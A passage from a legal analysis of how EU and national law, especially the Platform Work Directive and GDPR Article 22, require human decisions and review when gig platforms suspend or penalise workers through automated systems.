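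The decision does not give the number of riders who replied within six days and got their accounts back, so it is hard to judge how seriously the operations team took the replies.

Unlike the Dutch authority in the later Uber case, the Garante applied the contract exception to all of Foodinho's automated decisions, including the blocks, without examining whether each type had to be automatic. On that view, software may block a rider first if a person is available afterwards. This is reasonable for an expired driving licence, which an employee can check in a minute and the rider can replace. It is less convincing for suspected fraud, where the facts are often in dispute.

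### The court challenges and the second fine

Foodinho challenged the 2021 order, and a court in Milan annulled it in April 2022. The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, overturned that judgment in September 2023. Foodinho could have continued the case before the lower court but did not, so the order became final.

The second round of inspections took place entirely during the 17 months in which the first order stood annulled. This helps to explain why Foodinho had not carried out the order, though the GDPR applied throughout. The annulment is a weaker explanation for the year after the Cassation ruling. Most of the practices the Garante objected to were still in place when it issued its second decision, nearly 14 months after that ruling. The Garante treated the earlier order as an aggravating factor and found that Foodinho had made no significant change in response to it.

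Foodinho called the second case a photocopy of the first and argued that nobody should be punished twice for the same conduct. The Garante replied that it was examining a later period and new matters, such as deactivations and facial recognition. Foodinho also claimed that the Spanish regulator was responsible because the parent company in Barcelona owned the platform. The Court of Cassation had already rejected that argument in the first case. The Italian company signed the riders' contracts and managed their data under those contracts, so it was accountable for the software it used.

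In early 2024, during the second investigation, Foodinho deleted the unused rating, removed "Bad rating" and "Many reassignments" from its list of reasons, and assessed the risks of the excellence score. It also said it wanted to stop adjusting scores to the range within each city. It drafted new messages for riders, but only in English, and was still not using them in November 2024. None of these changes gave riders the right to have a person reconsider a score or a block.

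The new order was more specific about human intervention. It gave Foodinho 60 days to offer it, train the staff responsible and allow them to ignore the algorithm's output, so that they would not simply follow it. Within the same 60 days, the company had to rewrite its messages and begin checking the accuracy of its systems. It had a further 90 days to finish the checks.

The fine was nearly twice the first one, but the number of riders had roughly doubled too. Foodinho could settle the case by paying half, €2.5 million, within the time limit for an appeal. It is unclear whether it did so, whether it went to court again, or whether riders can now reach a reviewer with the power to correct a decision. The outcome of any challenge by Deliveroo to its 2021 fine is also unclear. Trade unions still use the rulings. NIdiL CGIL, the union for workers in non-standard jobs, has collected the court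 and Garante decisions since 2020 in a handbook for its officials to use, *Controvento. Manuale operativo Rider* (2026).

In 2026 the authorities in Milan placed Glovo's and Deliveroo's Italian companies under judicial supervision. The orders concern suspected labour exploitation, not automated decisions, so they are not evidence that either company has introduced or neglected human review.

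## What the EU Platform Work Directive requires

The European Union published the Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), on 11 November 2024, two days before the Garante's second decision against Foodinho. It requires every platform to do much of what the Garante ordered Foodinho to do. It also creates a presumption of employment, but most of its rules on algorithmic management, in Articles 7 to 11, apply regardless of a worker's employment status. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

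The directive covers more software than Article 22 GDPR does. Under Article 2(1)(i), an automated decision-making system is one that takes *or supports* decisions that significantly affect people doing platform work, such as those on pay, hours, assignments or accounts. A platform therefore can't avoid the rules by showing that an employee made the final choice.

### What platforms may not collect and what they must disclose

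Article 7(1) bans some uses of data outright. A platform may not use automated systems to:

- process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, or on private conversations;
- collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work;
- predict whether someone will use a fundamental right, such as joining a union;
- infer sensitive facts such as ethnic origin, migration status, health or union membership;
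- identify a person by comparing biometric data with a database of many people.

The bans apply from the start of recruitment. Recital 41 still allows a platform to compare a worker's face with that worker's own stored photo, if the GDPR permits it. Foodinho's facial recognition probably worked this way, so the directive alone would not have banned it.

The Commission originally proposed a general rule against processing any data not strictly necessary for the worker's contract. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a side-by-side table of the institutions' drafts from 15 November 2023, shows that the Council cut this rule from its version. The adopted directive has only the specific bans, though the GDPR's general limits on data collection still apply.

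A platform must also assess the data-protection risks of its systems. Under Article 8, it must ask workers and their representatives for their views and give the representatives the assessment. Taylor Wessing's *EU Platform Work Directive* (2025), a law firm's guide, presents this consultation as going beyond the GDPR. The GDPR already asks for such views "where appropriate", but under the Directive the platform no longer decides whether asking is appropriate.

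Article 9 requires the platform to tell workers in writing which systems it uses, what kinds of decisions those systems make or support, and the main parameters and their relative importance. The platform must also list the grounds for suspending accounts and refusing payment. Workers receive a concise version of this information by their first working day, again before changes that affect their work, and whenever they ask. They can also request the detailed version, which workers' representatives receive without asking.

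Giulia, the rider in Florence, would therefore learn the four components of her score and roughly how much each one counts. Marta, the driver with 60 paid cancellations, would know in advance that a high share of cancellations can lead to suspension, though she might still not learn the exact threshold. A bracketed sentence in the November 2023 draft would have exempted the concise information from confidentiality rules, but the adopted text doesn't include it. A platform can therefore still argue that a precise threshold is a trade secret.

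### Regular checks and the staff who carry them out

Article 10(1) requires platforms to oversee their automated systems. At least every two years, they must also evaluate how individual decisions affect workers, including their working conditions and equal treatment, and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. Parliament had asked for an evaluation every year.

If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination at work, or decisions that infringed someone's rights, Article 10(3) requires the platform to take steps to avoid such decisions in future, which can include changing or abandoning the system. Parliament had wanted platforms to stop using a system immediately if its risks to health, safety or fundamental rights could not be avoided or reduced. The final wording gives platforms more room to repair a system, but also more room to delay acting.

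Article 10(2) requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee and evaluate automated decisions, with the competence, training and authority to do so, including the authority to override those decisions. Platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise these staff for doing their job. The Commission's draft protected them only when they overrode automated decisions. The adopted wording, which came from the Council, is broader. For example, it also protects an employee who has reported that a fraud rule flags too many night drivers but has not yet reversed any suspensions.

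Article 10(2) protects people with "the function of oversight and evaluation" but doesn't mention employees who decide whether to suspend a worker. Parliament's version expressly included people who review decisions and gave them the power to reverse those decisions. A court could treat suspension decisions as part of oversight, but a platform could argue that its fraud team has a different function.

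### Decisions that a person must take

Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision of equivalent detriment, "shall be taken by a human being".

This clause was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal. Oxford Law Blogs described the proposed review as a "human after the loop", because a person would step in only after the software had decided and the worker had complained. Parliament wanted to bar software from a longer list of decisions, including disciplinary measures, changes to agreed terms and decisions affecting health and safety. It also wanted human oversight of all decisions affecting working conditions, but the negotiators dropped that requirement. The compromise leaves ordinary ride allocation and pricing to software.

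| Decision | Must a person take it? | Written reasons without a request? | Explanation and review on request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting, suspending or ending an account or contract | Yes, Article 10(5) | Yes, Article 11(1) | Yes, Article 11(1)–(2) |
| Another decision of equivalent detriment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refusing payment for work done | Only if the detriment is equivalent | Yes | Yes |
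| Changing contractual status or essential terms | Only if the detriment is equivalent | Yes | Yes |
| Allocating a ride, setting a price, calculating a score | Generally no | Generally no | Yes, if the system counts as automated decision-making |

The rights in the last two columns apply when software took or supported the decision.

According to recital 46, "restrict" covers any limit on a person's ability to work through the account, including limits on access to assignments. Ola's practice of quietly withholding rides from drivers it suspected of fraud would therefore require a human decision, even though the drivers kept their accounts. It is less clear whether a low score that lets a rider book only after others have chosen is also a restriction. Such a score limits access to work, but if every ranking counted as a restriction, people would have to make many of the allocation decisions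 that the negotiators had left to software.

Article 10(5) has no exception for urgent cases, unlike the approach the Garante accepted for Foodinho, where software could block first if a person was available afterwards. Even a ten-minute automatic pause is riskier for a platform under the directive than under Article 22 GDPR, because Article 10(5) sets no minimum length for a suspension. A platform could argue that such a short pause is not comparable to the other measures in the clause. For a reported assault, the safe course is to have someone on duty who can suspend the driver at once.

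Foodinho made roughly 148 blocks a day across Italy in 2022. If an employee spent five minutes deciding each one, the work would take about 12 hours a day. Many of those blocks concerned simple matters such as expired documents, but suspected fraud would often take longer than five minutes.

### Reasons, review and correction

Article 11 sets the rules for human review after a decision has been made. Under paragraph 1, a worker can obtain an oral or written explanation of any decision that an automated decision-making system took or supported. The platform must also provide a contact person to discuss the facts and reasons with the worker. It must send written reasons for suspensions, refused payments and other serious decisions no later than the day the decision takes effect, whether or not the worker asks.

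Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation even if software only supported the decision. This would have changed the position of the fourth Uber driver in the Amsterdam appeal, who had no right to an explanation of the software's part because a person had interviewed him.

The November 2023 draft had the words "that significantly affects them" in brackets after "any decision", and the adopted version omits them. The system must be one used for significant decisions, but the wording no longer requires the particular decision to be significant. A driver could therefore ask why he lost one €12 ride. Recital 49 also mentions explanations for a "set of decisions" and for the lack of a decision, which could help a driver whose income has fallen by a tenth without any single large loss.

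Such a driver still depends on the platform's records. Wang suggests that useful records would link changes in a worker's ranking or eligibility to dates, types of job and the work available at the time. A reviewer could use them to separate the effect of the software from a fall in demand. Article 11 requires an explanation but doesn't specify which records the platform must keep to support it.

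Under paragraph 2, the worker can ask the platform to review the decision. The platform has two weeks from receiving the request to send a written reply that is "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated". The Commission had proposed one week, or two for small and medium-sized companies. Parliament and the Council both preferred two weeks, and the final deadline applies to platforms of every size.

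Paragraph 3 requires the platform to correct a decision that infringes the worker's rights. If correction is impossible, it must offer adequate compensation. In either case, it must take steps to prevent similar decisions, which may mean changing the software. If Tomasz's appeal succeeds, the platform should therefore check whether its fraud rule flags trips through tunnels as faked locations.

### Which rules cover the self-employed

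Articles 7 to 11 also apply in principle to genuinely self-employed workers, because the EU adopted these rules partly as data-protection law. Articles 12 to 14, on health and safety and on consulting workers' representatives, cover only people who have an employment relationship or whom the law treats as having one.

Article 11(5) makes one large exception by excluding "business users" from the whole of Article 11. Another EU regulation, on fairness for businesses that use online platforms, defines business users broadly as people or companies that offer goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary as part of their trade. Wang notes that this regulation gives them ranking disclosures and a complaint procedure instead, subject to its own exemptions.

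Platforms may argue that self-employed drivers are business users. In 2017, however, the Court of Justice classified an Uber service as transport rather than as a mere online intermediary, which makes that argument harder for companies that operate the same way. Business users are excluded only from Article 11, so Article 10(5) would still require a human to decide whether to suspend them.

Self-employed workers also have weaker collective rights. Article 15 lets their representatives receive the impact assessment and the results of the two-yearly evaluation, and request reviews on workers' behalf, but only on data-protection matters and where national law provides for such representatives. It doesn't give representatives the right to take part in the evaluation, so a company whose platform workers are all self-employed could carry it out alone.

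### Tomasz's suspension under the directive

Suppose that Tomasz drives in a country that has copied the directive word for word, and that he is not a business user. Before he started, the platform told him that repeated trips with one passenger and implausible route data are grounds for suspension. The case could then run as follows:

- Thursday 14 January 2027, 23:40: The software flags his three trips. It may not log him out, so it sends the case to an employee on duty.
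- 23:50: The employee looks at the trips and suspends him. The platform owes him written reasons before midnight, and its message names the three trips and the jump in the route.
- Friday 15 January: Tomasz calls the contact person, who explains that the company suspects collusion and a faked location.
- Monday 18 January: He requests a review, mentions the tunnel and attaches the passenger's note.
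- Thursday 28 January: Two weeks have passed since the suspension.
- Monday 1 February: On the last permitted day, the platform replies that the gap begins at the tunnel entrance, and restores his account.

Tomasz now knows what to answer, and he can tell from the platform's reply whether anyone considered his answer. But if he works Monday to Friday, he has lost eleven days of work, or half of his €2,500 monthly income. Under its old procedure, the platform gave him a final answer after four days. The directive entitles him to a better answer but allows platforms more time to give it.

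Article 11(3) requires the platform to correct an unlawful decision "within two weeks of the adoption of the decision". Read literally, this period starts with the suspension and ends on 28 January, four days before the platform has to answer Tomasz. If he had waited until 27 January to complain, the platform would have had two weeks to reply but only one day to correct the decision.

The Council's draft had set a two-week limit without a starting point, and the negotiators added a starting point by November 2023. By "decision" they may have meant the outcome of the review, but the paragraph uses that word for the original measure. The EU's consolidated text shows that a February 2025 correction to the directive changed only a definition. Governments can remove the problem by setting a clearer or shorter deadline, since Article 26 allows rules more favourable to workers.

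Tomasz's claim to the lost €1,250 is uncertain too. The platform can restore his account but not the eleven days he lost, so he could argue that full correction is impossible and that it owes him compensation. He would first have to show that the suspension infringed his rights, and a mistaken suspicion may not be enough if the employee considered the evidence honestly and the platform met every deadline. He might rely on his contract or on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, but the directive doesn't give him a general right to compensation for a wrong decision.

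### What changes compared with Article 22 GDPR

The directive adds to the GDPR. An automatic deduction from a driver's pay, for example, may still need to fall under one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR, even where Article 10(5) of the directive doesn't require a person to decide.

| Point | Article 22 GDPR and related rules | Directive | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision before a suspension | Necessary unless an exception applies or the effect is too small | Always necessary, Article 10(5) | New |
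| Exceptions | Contract, law, explicit consent | None in Article 10(5) | New |
| Decisions that software only supports | Outside Article 22 if a person's involvement is meaningful | Covered by the rights to reasons and review | New |
| Reasons | Meaningful information about solely automated decisions, with a month or more to answer an access request | Written reasons by the day a serious decision takes effect | New |
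| Review | Human intervention after automated decisions under the contract or consent exception | Reply within two weeks, also after a human decision | New |
| Competence and authority | In regulators' guidelines | In binding text for oversight staff and contact persons | Clearer |
| Protection of staff who override software | None | Article 10(2) | New |
| Checks on the whole system | Not expressly in Article 22 | At least every two years | New |
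| Correction | A right to contest the decision | A duty to correct or compensate if rights were infringed | Clearer |
| How much thought makes a decision human | "Meaningful" involvement, according to the guidelines | No definition | Still undefined |

For suspensions, the most important change is probably that the directive allows no exceptions. Platforms can no longer justify an automated suspension by arguing that it was necessary for the contract or that the worker consented, the exceptions available under Article 22. Recital 39 also rejects consent more generally as a basis for processing platform workers' data, because they often can't refuse without harming their position. If the EU loosens Article 22 through the Digital Omnibus, Article 10(5) will still require a person to decide suspensions unless lawmakers also change the directive.

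### Whether a person can still approve everything

Article 10(5) does not set a minimum review time, list the evidence the employee must see or require her to hear the driver first. If the software flags Tomasz at 23:40 and she approves the suspension at 23:41 without opening the route, the platform could still say that a human being took the decision. Global Workplace Law & Policy's *Regulating algorithmic management in the Platform Work Directive* (2023) cited the Amsterdam appeal and its reference to a "symbolic act" while the directive was still under negotiation, so lawmakers could have known about the problem.

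The November 2023 draft required that a decision be taken "by a human being and not [solely] by automated decision-making systems". The brackets show that the negotiators had not agreed on "solely", which would have made the clause resemble Article 22 of the GDPR. Leaving the word out might have restricted the software's role more severely. The adopted version omits everything after "human being". Software may evidently still support a suspension, because Article 11(1) requires platforms to give reasons for suspensions that software supported, but the text doesn't limit that support.

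The GDPR standard should nevertheless be the minimum. Recital 48 presents the human decision as an addition to the GDPR's safeguards, so an approval too superficial to count as human involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR should not satisfy the Directive's stricter rule. On this reading, the employee's role in the decision must meet the Article 29 Working Party's test of meaningful involvement. No court has confirmed this reading yet, and a national judge could reach it only by interpretation.

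Other provisions make a token approval easier to expose:

- The written reasons have to match the case. Software can draft them, but a wrong or generic statement gives the driver something specific to challenge.
- The evaluation under Article 10(1) covers decisions that software supported, so it could show that one employee approved all 2,000 suspensions the system proposed.
- Article 21 requires member states to let courts order a platform to disclose evidence, even if it is confidential. A judge could request the access log and see that the employee never opened the route.
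- Data protection authorities enforce Articles 7 to 11 on data-protection matters, with fines up to the same ceiling as for breaches of Article 22.

None of these shifts the burden of proof on whether a person actually made the decision. Article 23 shifts it only for workers who appear to have lost their contracts because they used their rights under the directive. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's approach therefore remains useful, because it required Uber to support its account once the drivers had made theirs plausible.

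The later review has gaps as well. Article 11 is headed "Human review", but paragraph 2 requires only that *the platform* review the decision and reply, not that the reviewer be a different employee from the one who ordered the suspension. The contact person must have enough authority to discuss and clarify the decision, but not necessarily to reverse it. Privacy International, a British campaign group that proposed amendments to the draft, wanted reviewers to have the resources, competence and authority for the task. The final text meets that demand more clearly for oversight staff than for the people who answer appeals.

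### What scholars, unions and employers' advisers expect

Veale, Silberman and Binns (2022), in *Fortifying the Algorithmic Management Provisions in the Proposed Platform Work Directive*, thought the Commission's original provisions were well drafted on the whole, but expected fierce resistance to them during legislation, implementation and enforcement. The requirement that a human decide on suspensions survived the legislative process and went further than the proposal they assessed. Their warning about enforcement is still relevant because much depends on how national authorities interpret "human being".

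Witzak (2026), in *A window of opportunity at risk*, argues that individual rights remain largely ineffective when workers are scattered and the platform has most of the information. He wants enforceable rights to explanation and review, combined with stronger collective rights. His criticism applies to Article 11, which usually depends on workers knowing about the right and using it, though a representative can request a review on a worker's behalf where national law allows. Articles 9 and 10 come closer to what he wants, because representatives can use the disclosures and evaluations to find patterns that no single worker could see.

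Unions are concentrating on the national laws that implement the directive. In a guide for its members, the European Trade Union Confederation says that correct and worker-centred implementation "is not optional" (ETUC, 2026). That is right for the directive's minimum rules, but governments can choose whether to fill its gaps, for example by defining a meaningful decision or requiring a second reviewer.

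Business objections are mostly about cost. The trade news site PYMNTS warned in *EU May Regulate How Gig Platforms Use Algorithms* that the 2021 proposal's human supervision requirements, combined with reclassifying workers as employees, could discourage innovation and force start-ups to raise more money. The cost of deciding on suspensions should be modest for most platforms, because it grows with the number of accounts they block. A small platform may still struggle to keep someone available at night, and Article 10(5) makes no allowance for size.

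The duty to consult workers' representatives may be harder to carry out. In *EU Platform Work Directive*, an article from the employers' law firm Littler, Parekh and Bell call the consultation duties onerous and point to an obstacle in Germany. On 28 January 2026 the Federal Labour Court ruled that a delivery area run purely through an app is not an establishment that can have its own works council. German riders may therefore lack the works council that would normally represent them when a platform evaluates its software, unless the national law creates another way to involve them.

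## How far the rules bind in national and international law

The GDPR applies directly in every member state, but the Platform Work Directive binds companies mainly through national laws. Germany had not published a draft law when the directive's deadline passed on 2 December 2026. Whether Tomasz has a right without exceptions to have a person decide on his suspension therefore depends, for now, on the country he drives in.

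### Who met the deadline

On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three countries that had adopted the required laws: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. On 3 December, Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, counted a fourth, Lithuania. Lithuania's parliament passed the changes on 1 December by 93 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, according to its press release, published by ELTA as *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, names the same four countries.

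The Directive required national rules to be in force by its deadline, but 15min's *Nuo sausio* reports that the Lithuanian changes apply only from January, shortly after that deadline.

Lithuania's law requires platforms to ensure proper human oversight of automated decisions. Angeloska (2026), in *Skaitmeninių platformų darbuotojams*, an article on the governing Social Democrats' website, adds that workers can demand an explanation of any automated decision and ask for a review. The platform must answer within a set time and correct breaches. This is close to Article 11 of the Directive.

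The Lithuanian rule on suspensions is harder to judge from politicians' statements. Jūratė Zailskienė, a deputy speaker, said workers must be able to demand that a person take the essential decisions. The Directive requires a person to decide on a suspension even if the worker doesn't demand it, so the Lithuanian law would fall below the EU minimum if it made human review depend on a request.

Laurynas Šedvydis, who chairs the parliament's human rights committee, said that Lithuania was going slightly beyond that minimum. He may have meant the workplace safety rules that the labour ministry, Socialinės apsaugos ir darbo ministerija (2026), proposed in April, which also covered employees outside platforms whose work is organised by automated systems. The business confederation LVK (2026) had already objected in March that this extension was wider national regulation, not transposition. Even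 if the final law kept it, the safety duties would not give a warehouse employee human review of a dismissal.

Estonia's law makes platforms explain how automated decisions affect workers and gives workers more ways to contest those decisions, according to Деловые ведомости's *Работа через приложения по-новому* (2026). Деловые ведомости's *Новые требования к платформам не пугают Bolt и Wolt* (2026) reported in August, while the law was still a bill, that Bolt and Wolt expected no serious changes to how they worked. The companies may already have had people deciding on suspensions, or they may have expected the new duties to be easy to meet. Their confidence may also have been about employment status, since reclassifying workers as employees would cost them far more than hiring reviewers.

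Slovakia's parliament approved the law in September (Teraz.sk, *Podmienky práce pre digitálne platformy sa sprísnia*, 2026), and the president had signed it by mid-October. Teraz.sk's *Digitálne platformy čakajú prísne pravidlá, prezident podpísal zákon* (2026) gives most prominence to supervision. Platforms must register their activity with the National Labour Inspectorate and supply data such as the number of workers, their incomes and their working time. An inspector would still have to ask separately how many accounts a platform had suspended and who made those decisions.

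In all four countries, the data protection authority enforces the data-protection provisions of these rules, as the Directive requires. In Italy, that authority is the Garante.

Most of the other governments were well behind. Eight, including Germany and Denmark, had published no draft by 1 December, according to Simet and Bacciarelli, and France's labour minister had conceded that France would be late. In September Germany's Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, passed a resolution asking the federal government to present a bill soon. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) notes that the resolution is not binding. The resolution's most far-reaching demand is that delivery platforms employ couriers directly rather than through subcontractors.

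Finland put a draft out for comment in July, after a working group of officials, employers and unions failed to agree, according to Valtioneuvosto's *Luonnos uudesta alustatyölaista lausuntokierrokselle* (2026). The government submitted its bill on 5 November, less than four weeks before the deadline, according to Tiedonantaja's *PAM tiukkana esityksestä alustatyölaiksi* (2026). Poland was only about to start its consultation in August, according to gov.pl's *The draft Platform Work Act has been included in the government's legislative* (2026). Malta and Cyprus already have laws that give platform workers employment status, Haász reports, but such a law does not in itself put a person in charge of suspensions.

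According to Stawiska, unions warn that some countries plan to weaken existing labour law. Article 26 of the Directive forbids governments to use the Directive as grounds for lowering the general level of protection workers already have.

### The Czech bill compared with the Directive

The Czech bill is further along than most. Novinky's *Zákon o platformové práci se ve Sněmovně přiblížil ke schválení* reports that the lower house sent it to its final round in late November and that the economic committee recommended the government's version without changes. Szabová's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (2026) summarises the August draft, which was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

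| Point | Directive | Czech draft, as Szabová summarises it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a person must take | Restricting, suspending or ending an account or contract, and anything equally harmful | Restricting or ending a contract, or cancelling an account | Possibly weaker |
| Power to override the software | Enough trained and competent staff, protected against dismissal for doing this work | A designated person with authority to override | Possibly weaker |
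| Explanation on request | Without undue delay | 15 days | More definite, if the limit binds the platform |
| Written reasons without a request | Suspension or termination, refused payment, changed contractual status | The same | Copied |
| Reply to a request for review | Two weeks | Two weeks | Copied |
| Correcting an unlawful decision | Within two weeks, with compensation if correction is impossible | Within two weeks, or compensation within two months | Adds a deadline for paying |
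| Evaluation of the systems | At least every two years | At least every two years | Copied |

The first row matters most to Tomasz, whose platform suspended his account without cancelling it. If the Czech act omits temporary suspensions, software could still log him out at 23:40 without breaching it. The omission may be only in the summary, since the draft lists suspensions among the decisions that need written reasons.

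The "or" in the Czech draft's rule on correction could also let a platform choose between correcting a decision and paying compensation. Under the Directive, it may pay compensation only if it can't correct the decision. With a free choice, a platform could pay a driver it wanted to be rid of and keep his account closed. But the draft ties correction to the finding that the decision infringed the worker's rights. If the two weeks start with that finding, the draft would fix a problem with the Directive's deadline, which can expire before the platform has to answer the worker.

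Penalties depend on which authority takes the case. The labour inspectorates can impose fines of CZK 200,000 to CZK 3 million, or roughly €8,000 to €120,000. For data-protection breaches, the maximum is €20 million or 4% of annual global turnover, as under the GDPR. For a company with Uber's 2025 turnover, 4% is about €1.78 billion, nearly 15,000 times the highest labour fine. A platform accused of approving suspensions without real review would therefore have good reason to argue that the case is a labour matter. In serious cases the authorities can also ban a platform from operating, which might concern it more than the highest labour fine.

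### What a driver can do where the deadline was missed

Once the deadline for transposing a directive has passed, a person can rely on its clear and unconditional provisions against the state, but the Court of Justice has long refused to extend this to disputes with private companies. Article 10(5), on suspensions, is probably clear enough. A courier for a delivery app run by a city could try to invoke it, but a driver in Berlin can't use it against Uber or Bolt. A German authority can't fine those companies for breaching it either, because a state that has failed to transpose a directive may not enforce it against a company.

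The driver in Berlin still has some options:

- He can use the GDPR, including access to his data, Article 22 and a complaint to the data protection authority. The Dutch authority based its fine on Uber entirely on the GDPR.
- He can ask a court to interpret existing national law in line with the Directive. If his contract lets the platform suspend him for "good cause", the judge could require that a person examined the cause first. But a judge can't read a national law as the opposite of what it clearly provides.
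- He can claim damages from the state for failing to transpose the Directive. He would have to prove that this failure caused his loss, and so, in practice, that a person would have cleared him. For the €1,250 that Tomasz lost in eleven working days, few lawyers would take the case.

The Commission can take a government to the Court of Justice for late transposition after two written warnings. On the day of the deadline, it only urged governments to transpose the Directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Simet and Bacciarelli want it to open proceedings promptly. They cite earlier fines of €34 million for Germany over a directive on whistle-blowers, and €6.8 million plus €19,700 a day for Spain over one on work-life balance.

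Such fines put pressure on governments only slowly. The deadline for implementing the Whistleblower Directive was in December 2021, and the judgment against Germany came in March 2025. At that pace, a judgment on the Platform Work Directive would come in early 2030, and any fine would go to the EU budget, not to drivers.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

Where governments are late, Article 22 GDPR is the main rule on automated suspensions, and the Commission has proposed to loosen it. Its Digital Omnibus of November 2025 would replace the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with conditions under which a company may take one. These conditions, contract, law and explicit consent, are already exceptions in Article 22. People would keep the right to human intervention and to contest the decision afterwards.

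A rule that allows automated decisions only under three conditions still forbids them otherwise, so EDRi's objection that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition may overstate the change. The change to the contract exception is more important, because automation could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken the decision just as well.

The Commission argues, with some force, that companies need to know when they may automate. The proposal would remove the risk that the Amsterdam appeal rulings and a strict reading of "necessary" together make ordinary ride matching unlawful. Drivers could still complain to a person.

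But the same wording would cover decisions that a person could easily take, such as Uber's 126 deactivations for low ratings in 2021. Under the proposal, that small number would no longer be evidence that automation was unnecessary, but Uber would still have to show that removing low-rated drivers was necessary for the contract. Human review would come after the decision instead of before it, so it would reach only the drivers who complain.

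A narrower amendment could have met the Commission's concern, for example by allowing automation where the volume or speed of decisions makes a prior human decision impractical. That test would allow automated ride matching but not the automated removal of a driver whose average rating has been falling for weeks.

If Article 22 of the GDPR were loosened, Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive would still cover suspensions of platform workers. But Article 22 would remain the only rule that could require human involvement before an ordinary pay deduction like Ola's, and the looser version might not require it.

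The proposal is not law, because the Council and Parliament still have to agree on a text. According to EDRi, the member states' first compromise draft dropped the change to Article 22. Parliament does not expect to have its position before February 2027.

### The AI Act's later start

On the same day in November 2025, the Commission also proposed amending the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The two proposals are easy to confuse because both are called Digital Omnibus. The AI amendment has been in force since July 2026. It postpones the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and does not change Article 22 GDPR.

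High-risk systems include AI that decides whether to end a working relationship, monitors and evaluates people at work, or allocates tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. An excellence score like Foodinho's fits that description if the software behind it counts as AI. Matching drivers to passengers purely by distance probably doesn't fit it. The duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027.

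The delayed duties would help a reviewer more than they would directly help a driver. A developer has to design the system so that a person can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The company using the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. Unlike Article 10(5), these rules do not require a person to take each decision, so a platform could meet them with a well-trained supervisor who rarely intervenes.

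Despite the delay, the GDPR already applies to automated suspensions, and so does the Directive wherever national law has implemented it. The delay mainly affects employees outside platforms, whom the Directive does not cover and for whom the AI Act would have been the more detailed law.

### The United Kingdom's replacement of Article 22

Britain has already gone further than the Commission proposes. It kept the GDPR as national law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which have bound companies since February 2026.

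Companies in Britain may now let software alone make most significant decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions, though they still need an ordinary legal basis for using the data. The strict limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. Companies must tell people about any significant decision made by software alone and let them state their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

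If Tomasz drove in London, the block at 23:40 could therefore be lawful even if no one had looked at his trips. He would be entitled to human intervention afterwards, but the new articles set no deadline for it, unlike the Directive, which sets a limit of two weeks.

The Act improves on the old text in one respect, by defining a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", a definition the EU has only in guidelines and case law. Whoever assesses that involvement must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, so a platform would have a weak defence if its employee merely confirmed a fraud score. The government can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful. However, a stricter definition would have less effect than in the EU, because a British platform that fails the test usually has not broken a ban but owes the driver a later review.

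A British driver blocked today would argue less than the drivers in the Amsterdam appeal did about whether a person made the original decision, and more about whether anyone properly reconsidered it.

### The ILO convention

In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted its first convention on platform work. The draft from the first round of negotiations in 2025 would require platforms to tell workers about automated systems that affect their working conditions or access to work. Workers would also get a written explanation of important automated decisions and a review by a person, without undue delay.

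If the final text kept that approach, it provides for human review after a suspension, as British law does, rather than a human decision beforehand. That would still be a considerable gain for drivers in countries without any rule on automated suspensions, but it would add little for drivers in Lithuania or Estonia.

The convention doesn't bind anyone yet. An ILO convention binds only countries that ratify it, and normally enters into force twelve months after the second ratification. Even if two countries had ratified this one on the day of the vote, it could not have taken effect before June 2027. Simet and Bacciarelli urge governments to ratify it as a worldwide minimum. A country that ratifies it would then have to implement it, usually through its own legislation, before a driver could expect a platform to follow it.

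## How to set up reviewers who can overrule the software

The law can require a person to decide on suspensions, but the platform still chooses who that person is, what appears on their screen and how long they have for each case. The most practical advice on these choices comes from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch regulator that fined Uber in 2026. It published a draft guide to meaningful human intervention in March 2025 and the final version that July. Both versions have four parts, covering people, technology and design, process, and governance. The AP's *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) presents the guide as practical help and leaves open what counts as a decision or a significant effect. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the regulator also asks for reviewers with enough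 AI literacy and for monitoring of how often they override the software.

### Whether people correct software

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to uphold a wrong flag. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes discount its advice even when it still does better than a human. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes evidence for both and concludes that a score's influence depends heavily on the setting.

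Experience does not remove automation bias. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the EU institutions' data protection authority, the EDPS, cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy dropped significantly, whatever their level of experience.

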